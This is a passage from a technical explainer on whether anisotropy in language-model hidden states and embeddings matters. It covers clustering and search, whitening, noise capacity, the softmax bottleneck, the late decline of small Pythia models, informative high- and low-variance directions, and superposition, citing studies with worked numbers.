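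Anisotropy should therefore help text clustering when the large directions distinguish the topics. Ait-Saada and Nadif studied this in *Is anisotropy truly harmful? A case study on text clustering* (2023) and, according to Mickus and Attieh, found that encouraging strong anisotropy produced good representations for clustering. Tsukagoshi and Sasano summarise the work more cautiously in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), saying that more isotropy doesn't necessarily improve clustering.

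Isotropy more often helps in search and graded similarity tasks, because these compare vectors without a trained output layer to correct for the large directions. Clusters can also interfere with these comparisons. If a multilingual model groups its sentences by language, a French sentence may be closer to an unrelated French sentence than to its own English translation. This grouping would help with identifying languages but hurt search across them. Mickus and Attieh cite studies in which more isotropic vectors worked better for cross-lingual tasks and document search.

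*REZE* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that produce text embeddings for specialised fields. Compared with standard training on the same kind of data, its regulariser more than tripled IsoScore on finance and code benchmarks and more than doubled it on chemistry. Training data that matched the final task poorly also harmed the models' performance less. However, the regulariser limits how far training disrupts the original geometry, so the higher isotropy may be a side effect rather than the cause of this improvement.

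Greater isotropy doesn't always help, even on similarity tasks. Mickus and Attieh cite a 2021 experiment in which Rajaee and Pilehvar fine-tuned models to score sentence similarity and found that enforcing isotropy made them worse. They suggest that these models had learned to do the task by assigning sentences to clusters. The best geometry for comparing vectors that weren't trained for a task may therefore not be the best one to impose on a model that can learn its own.

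## Does low isotropy mean that a model wastes capacity?

GPT-2's hidden states have a participation ratio (PR) close to 1 in 768 dimensions. Whether this means the model could manage with far fewer coordinates depends on what "capacity" means. Low isotropy doesn't limit what a linear classifier can separate, but it can reduce how much information can be recovered after noise is added. We can't tell from the covariance spectrum how many predictions the output layer can express or how many features the space can hold.

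### What a linear map can undo

Whitening turns a vector x into y = A(x − μ), where μ is the mean and A is an invertible matrix if every variance is above zero. Suppose a linear classifier gives x the score w · x + b. Substituting x = A⁻¹y + μ gives

w · x + b = (A⁻ᵀw) · y + (b + w · μ)

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The right-hand side is a linear classifier for the whitened vectors, and it gives every point the same score as before. For example, if two coordinates have mean 0 and variances 100 and 0.01, whitening multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. The classifier 3x1 + 200x2 then becomes 30y1 + 20y2. Any IsoScore above 0 is therefore compatible with the same separations, as long as no direction is completely empty.

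But the two classifiers may not be equally easy to learn, because the first needs a weight of 200 and weight decay discourages large weights. The equivalence is also inexact inside a transformer, because normalisation divides each vector by its overall size, which depends mostly on its largest components.

### Noise and limited precision

Variance matters more when something disturbs the vectors. Suppose a Gaussian cloud passes through a channel that adds independent Gaussian noise of equal variance in every direction. The information that the noisy vector carries about the original, in bits, is

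information = sum over directions of ½ log2(1 + variance/noise variance)

The table compares three two-dimensional clouds with total variance 10:

| Variances | IsoScore | Bits, noise variance 1 | Bits, noise variance 0.01 | Bits, noise variance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1 | 2.58 | 8.97 | 0.070 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.22 | 2.16 | 8.24 | 0.069 |
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 4.98 | 0.069 |

The even cloud always carries the most information, but IsoScore poorly predicts the size of the difference. With noise variance 1, the second cloud has an IsoScore of only 0.22 but carries 84% as much information as the first. When the noise is very strong, the shape of the cloud hardly matters. When the noise is weak, a cloud with no variance in one direction loses almost half the information, while a cloud with a little variance there loses little.

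The same holds in many dimensions. The earlier cloud with variance 1,000 in one direction and 1 in each of the other 767 has an IsoScore of 0.003. With a noise variance of 0.01, it carries about 2,560 bits, 85% of what an isotropic cloud with the same total variance would carry.

Computer rounding differs somewhat from this noise because larger numbers are rounded more coarsely. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, representable numbers are 1 apart between 128 and 256 but only about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2. A small coordinate therefore stays precise even when another coordinate is much larger, but a small difference between two large coordinates is lost. For example, 200.3 and 200.1 both round to 200.

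### The softmax bottleneck

The width of the hidden state limits the output layer in a different way. If the final hidden states for a set of contexts are the rows of a matrix H with n columns, and W is the unembedding matrix, then the table of next-token scores is HWᵀ. Its rank cannot exceed n, however many tokens the vocabulary has. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that if n is less than rank(A) − 1, where A is the table of true log probabilities, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context.

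For example, if the embeddings are one-dimensional and the rows for "small", "medium" and "large" are −1, 0 and 1, a hidden state h gives them scores of −h, 0 and h. "Medium" can never score higher than both of the others, and its probability never exceeds one third. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) studies tokens that can never be the top prediction and, as its title indicates, finds that they are rare in real models.

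*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough for a model to give the top token its correct probability to any precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary. One way to let any token be the most likely is to place all the rows of the output matrix on a circle and point the hidden state at the desired token. But with 201,088 evenly spaced tokens on a circle of radius 1, making a token 100 times as likely as each of its neighbours would take a hidden state about 9 billion units long. Such a model works in exact arithmetic but would be useless on a real computer.

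Contexts with many plausible next tokens need more dimensions. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman show in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) that a model needs at least 2k dimensions to represent every equal split of probability among k tokens. The 2,880 coordinates of gpt-oss-120b would therefore be enough for any 1,440 equally likely tokens, if the rest of the model could produce ideal hidden states. If the hidden states are imperfect, the requirement rises by a factor that grows with the logarithm of vocabulary size divided by k.

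None of these limits depends on isotropy. The cloud with one dominant direction has full rank, so in exact arithmetic it allows the same range of predictions as an isotropic cloud.

Anisotropy could, however, reduce how many contexts a simple memory can store. Zucchet and colleagues analyse an output matrix that sums, over all contexts, the product of each context's target scores and its hidden state. When one context is read out, every other context with an overlapping hidden state adds interference. For random unit vectors, the average squared overlap is 1/n, and the matrix can store a number of contexts proportional to n times the vocabulary size, divided by k.

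If the vectors are anisotropic, centred and similar in length, their average squared overlap is about 1/PR instead of 1/n. By the same reasoning, this memory would store a number of contexts proportional to PR. A trained output matrix could recover much of the lost capacity by giving less weight to the dominant directions, as whitening does.

### The late decline of small Pythia models

*Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) links the softmax bottleneck to saturation, a problem in which small models, including the smaller Pythia models, get worse late in training. Between its best and final checkpoints, Pythia-160M's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 79.6% to 73.4%. Its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, rose from 24.6 to 32.9.

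Around the time of the decline, the singular values of the unembedding matrix became nearly equal, and then one grew far larger than the rest. The average cosine similarity between final hidden states also rose sharply.

Godey and colleagues tested how much rank the output layer needs by freezing several pretrained models and training new output layers of limited rank on about 150 million tokens. Performance got noticeably worse when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. This is good evidence that these hidden states need a fairly wide output layer, but weaker evidence about small models, which learn their hidden states together with the output layer and might adapt to a narrow one.

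They also estimated the rank of language itself, using tables of how often each token follows each sequence of four tokens. Approximating these tables with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the error, which became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions.

These figures can't be compared directly with a model's width, because they describe probabilities, while the bottleneck limits the rank of the scores. If 50,000 contexts each have a different next token that is certain to follow, the probability table has rank 50,000, but the circle construction can approximate it with scores of rank 2.

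*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested the limit on the scores themselves. Izzo took about 84,000 contexts from the Pythia training data, counted which tokens followed each one, and fitted a score table of rank 2,560, the width of Pythia-2.8B. The table matched the counts much more closely than even the largest trained Pythia models did, so a rank limit of 2,560 does not explain the models' worse fit on these contexts.

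The fit could choose a separate hidden state for every context, whereas a real model has to compute its hidden states from the text. Izzo also notes that the result may not hold for a much larger set of contexts. The result is compatible with a bottleneck below rank 1,000, so it doesn't rule out the explanation for the smallest models.

### Learning through a narrow output layer

The rank of the output layer can also affect learning. Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that were identical except for this rank, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. Every increase in rank lowered the loss. The highest-rank model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the lowest-rank model reached after about 11 billion, a 16-fold difference.

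They attribute this to the gradients. At each prediction, training computes a desired change for every token's score, then passes these changes back through the unembedding matrix to the hidden state, which has far fewer dimensions. In several model families, the part of the gradient lost at this step had 95–99% of the original gradient's length.

Losing a part with 98% of the original length is less drastic than it sounds, because the remaining part still has 20% of that length. The squared lengths of the two parts, not the lengths themselves, add up to the original squared length. A randomly chosen set of 768 directions in GPT-2's 50,257-dimensional score space would keep about 12% of the length and lose a part with 99%, so the loss is roughly what the ratio of width to vocabulary size predicts. Making the variances of the unembedding matrix more even without changing its rank would not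 change which part is lost.

A model can fail to learn something it has room to represent. In one artificial language, each sequence repeats a single random token, so two dimensions are enough in principle. A model with 576 dimensions learned this language when the vocabulary was small, but failed at every learning rate tested when the vocabulary had 131,072 tokens.

### Does low rank cause poor performance?

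*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, by Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, tests whether the effective rank of the unembedding matrix predicts how well a model performs. They trained 108 models based on the OLMo design on 8 to 128 billion tokens. The models have 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting the token tables. They report effective rank as a percentage of its maximum.

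Models with a higher effective rank usually had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. The effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss of about 6.5.

Kulkarni and colleagues also trained a 14-million-parameter model to match Pythia-14M, except that its attention and feed-forward blocks ran one after the other instead of in parallel. Pythia-14M's loss rose late in training as its effective rank dropped sharply. The matched model showed neither change, so this decline isn't inevitable in small models.

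Another version, trained with smaller batches, had a much lower effective rank but no rise in loss, so low rank can occur without a decline in performance. This result only partly tests whether low rank eventually causes a decline, because this version was trained on 8 billion tokens, while the Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion.

Training choices affect both effective rank and loss, often in different ways:

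| Change in training | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises, mostly in small models | Improves, then worsens |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Worsens in the smallest models; moderate increases help larger ones |
| Final learning rate at 10% of its peak instead of 0–1% | Rises | Worsens |
| More training tokens | Rises | Improves |

The last row reflects both more training tokens and larger batches, because Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed. Larger batches raise effective rank on their own.

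Low rank was a clearer warning sign of high loss after quantisation, which stores a trained model's weights with fewer bits. In the 4-million-parameter models, a lower effective rank almost always went with a higher loss after quantisation. Some of these models had performed well before it despite an extremely low rank. The pattern was weaker at 28 million parameters and inconsistent at 75 million.

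This fits the channel calculation, in which noise hides small variations first. But weak weight decay, which produced the very low ranks, could also have made other weights harder to round. Quantising the unembedding matrix separately from the rest of the model would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Information in the largest directions

A dominant direction isn't necessarily wasted space. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight models on five tasks with two possible answers each. They then discarded every coordinate except the one with the largest variance and classified each text by whether that coordinate was above or below a threshold. These are the average scores over the five tasks:

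| Model | Full model | One coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9 | 79.7 |
| ALBERT | 85.4 | 80.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1 | 74.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7 | 75.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| BERT | 83.6 | 69.4 |
| DistilBERT | 80.5 | 63.9 |
| RoBERTa | 88.2 | 71.2 |

In GPT-2, one coordinate was nearly as accurate as all 768 together. BERT's highest-variance coordinate did much worse, but on one task the coordinate with the fifth-highest variance came within 0.6% of the full model. Coordinates with more variance generally gave better accuracy.

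Fine-tuning may have put much of this information in the dominant coordinate, because training with two labels increases the variance in the direction that separates them. The experiment therefore shows that a dominant coordinate can encode the answer to a simple question, but not that it did so before fine-tuning. A two-way decision needs only one number, so a model can make it using one dimension and still need the rest for other tasks.

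### Information in the smallest directions

Small directions can matter too, as Holmström and colleagues' language test showed. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) reports a related effect in the output layers of ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models.

Xu ranked the directions of the final hidden state by how strongly the unembedding matrix amplifies them. Xu then replaced the hidden state's components along the weakest 5% of directions with their averages over many texts, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same magnitude. The replacement changed the logits less than the random changes did, but it changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much on average.

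Most of the vocabulary is irrelevant to any one prediction. After "She poured the milk into the", the likely tokens might be "cup" and "glass". If their scores are 10.1 and 10.0, raising the score of "glass" by 0.2 reverses the prediction, while much larger changes to the scores of thousands of unlikely tokens don't affect it. Likely tokens tend to differ along directions in which the vocabulary as a whole varies little.

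The average effect comes largely from a minority of texts. Depending on the model, only 47–68% of texts showed a larger total change in prediction than they did under random changes.

Xu centred the unembedding matrix, so its weakest directions are those in which the token vectors vary least. These may not be the directions in which the hidden states vary least. In every model, deleting the weakest 5%, 10% or 20% of directions raised the loss more than deleting the same number of random directions. Taking the hidden states' variance into account when choosing directions caused much less damage in most models. Low variance in the token vectors therefore shouldn't be treated as spare capacity, but the variance of the hidden states can help to decide which directions to remove.

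### Shortening text embeddings

Some embeddings have more coordinates than their tasks require. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano studied models that take a task instruction along with the text, and kept only the first part of each vector. With 2 of its 3,584 coordinates, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.34 on classification, slightly above the 75.69 that the smaller E5-large scored with all 1,024. Clustering scores fell by about 0.8 points with 128 coordinates, and search scores fell by about 1.5 with 512.

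The geometry of gte-Qwen2's vectors also depended on the instruction. Tsukagoshi and Sasano measured it on 10,000 Wikipedia texts, and the PR values below follow from their IsoScores:

| Instruction for | IsoScore | PR | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.0052 | 20 | 22 |
| Clustering | 0.0058 | 22 | 11 |
| Search queries | 0.0779 | 280 | 32 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.0784 | 282 | 38 |

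The same weights produce a PR of 20 with one instruction and 280 with another, so the model has room for more varied vectors even when its score for classification is low. The classification instruction probably leads the model to leave out differences that the task doesn't need.

In the truncation experiment, keeping random coordinates worked about as well as keeping the first ones, which suggests that the useful information is spread over many coordinates. If two principal components are each a mixture of all 3,584 coordinates, two coordinates can be enough to recover both. The experiment is good evidence that coordinates are redundant, and it justifies using shorter vectors for classification, but it doesn't show that low-variance directions are useless.

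### Word senses in multilingual models

A model that covers many languages has to fit more into the same number of dimensions. In *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, Trott and Rivière tested whether this makes it worse at distinguishing the senses of a word, such as "lamb" in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". For 20 English or Spanish models and four multilingual ones, they compared the cosine distance between a word's vectors in two sentences with human ratings of how related the meanings were.

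At the same size and depth, the multilingual models explained less of the variation in human ratings, with an R² about 0.16 lower. Their isotropy was also slightly lower, by about 0.02. Trott and Rivière measured isotropy by centring the token vectors in each sentence and averaging the cosine distance between them.

That difference may come from how the models split words. After centring, the vectors in a sentence add up to zero. If they have similar lengths, the average cosine distance between M different tokens is close to M/(M − 1) whatever the shape of the point cloud, so it falls from about 1.17 for seven tokens to 1.14 for eight. The multilingual models split the two key words into 0.23 and 0.43 more tokens on average, which could account for most of the gap in isotropy.

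Isotropy alone also explained little of the difference in performance. The number of tokens per word and the attention paid to the word that settles the meaning each explained much more, although stronger attention was unexpectedly associated with worse performance. Together, the three measures accounted for the multilingual penalty. Because the study is correlational, it supports the idea that multilingual models face some limit but doesn't show that uneven variance is the cause.

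### More features than dimensions

Superposition is the idea that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. If a model does this, uneven variance does not necessarily limit it to fewer features than dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies how superposition happens in small artificial networks.

Three features can be represented in a plane by three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, the hidden vector's dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative numbers to zero recovers (1, 0, 0) exactly. If two features are present, each with value 1, both are recovered as 0.5. If all three are present with value 1, the vectors sum to zero and none of the features can be recovered.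 The scheme therefore works well only when few features are present at once.

In high-dimensional spaces, even random directions are nearly perpendicular, as *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also notes, so there is room for many of them. A standard probability bound shows that 4,096 dimensions can hold at least 28,000 directions with every pairwise cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. Whether a network can use them all depends on how many features are present at once and how the network reads those features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that any claim that a network represents more features than it has dimensions needs a criterion for which features are recoverable.

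The covariance spectrum doesn't show how many of these features there are. If the three features above vary independently and by equal amounts, the cloud has the same variance in every direction of the plane, so its IsoScore is 1 and its PR is 2. Two perpendicular features or 100 features spaced evenly around a circle would give the same result. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that a covariance matrix for N neurons has at most N non-zero eigenvalues, so it can't reveal more than N features.

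A single axis can also hold two features if they point in opposite directions and don't occur together. The IsoScore is then 0 in any space with more than one dimension. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives each of these two features half a dimension, using a measure of how much of a dimension a feature has to itself:

share of feature i = |di|² / sum over all j of (ui · dj)²

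Here di is the vector for feature i, and ui is the same vector scaled to length 1. Each of the three features in the plane has a share of 2/3. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) shows that the shares add up to at most the rank of the matrix of feature vectors, so adding more features leaves each with a smaller share.

Like cosines, the shares depend on the scale of the axes. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the same point about overlaps between features in general. But whitening cannot remove superposition, because no linear map can make three directions in a plane mutually perpendicular.

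It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes superposition itself as likely to occur in real networks, but the particular arrangements of features as much less certain.

Even without superposition, a model can use every dimension and still have a low IsoScore. Suppose a model with 768 dimensions gives each of 768 independent features its own perpendicular direction, with value 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. The most common feature appears in half of all tokens, the second in a quarter, the third in a sixth, and so on down to 0.065% for the last. Rare features contribute little variance, so the participation ratio is only about 58 and the IsoScore is 0.07. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), frequent features also tend to have longer vectors, which would make the variances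 even more uneven.
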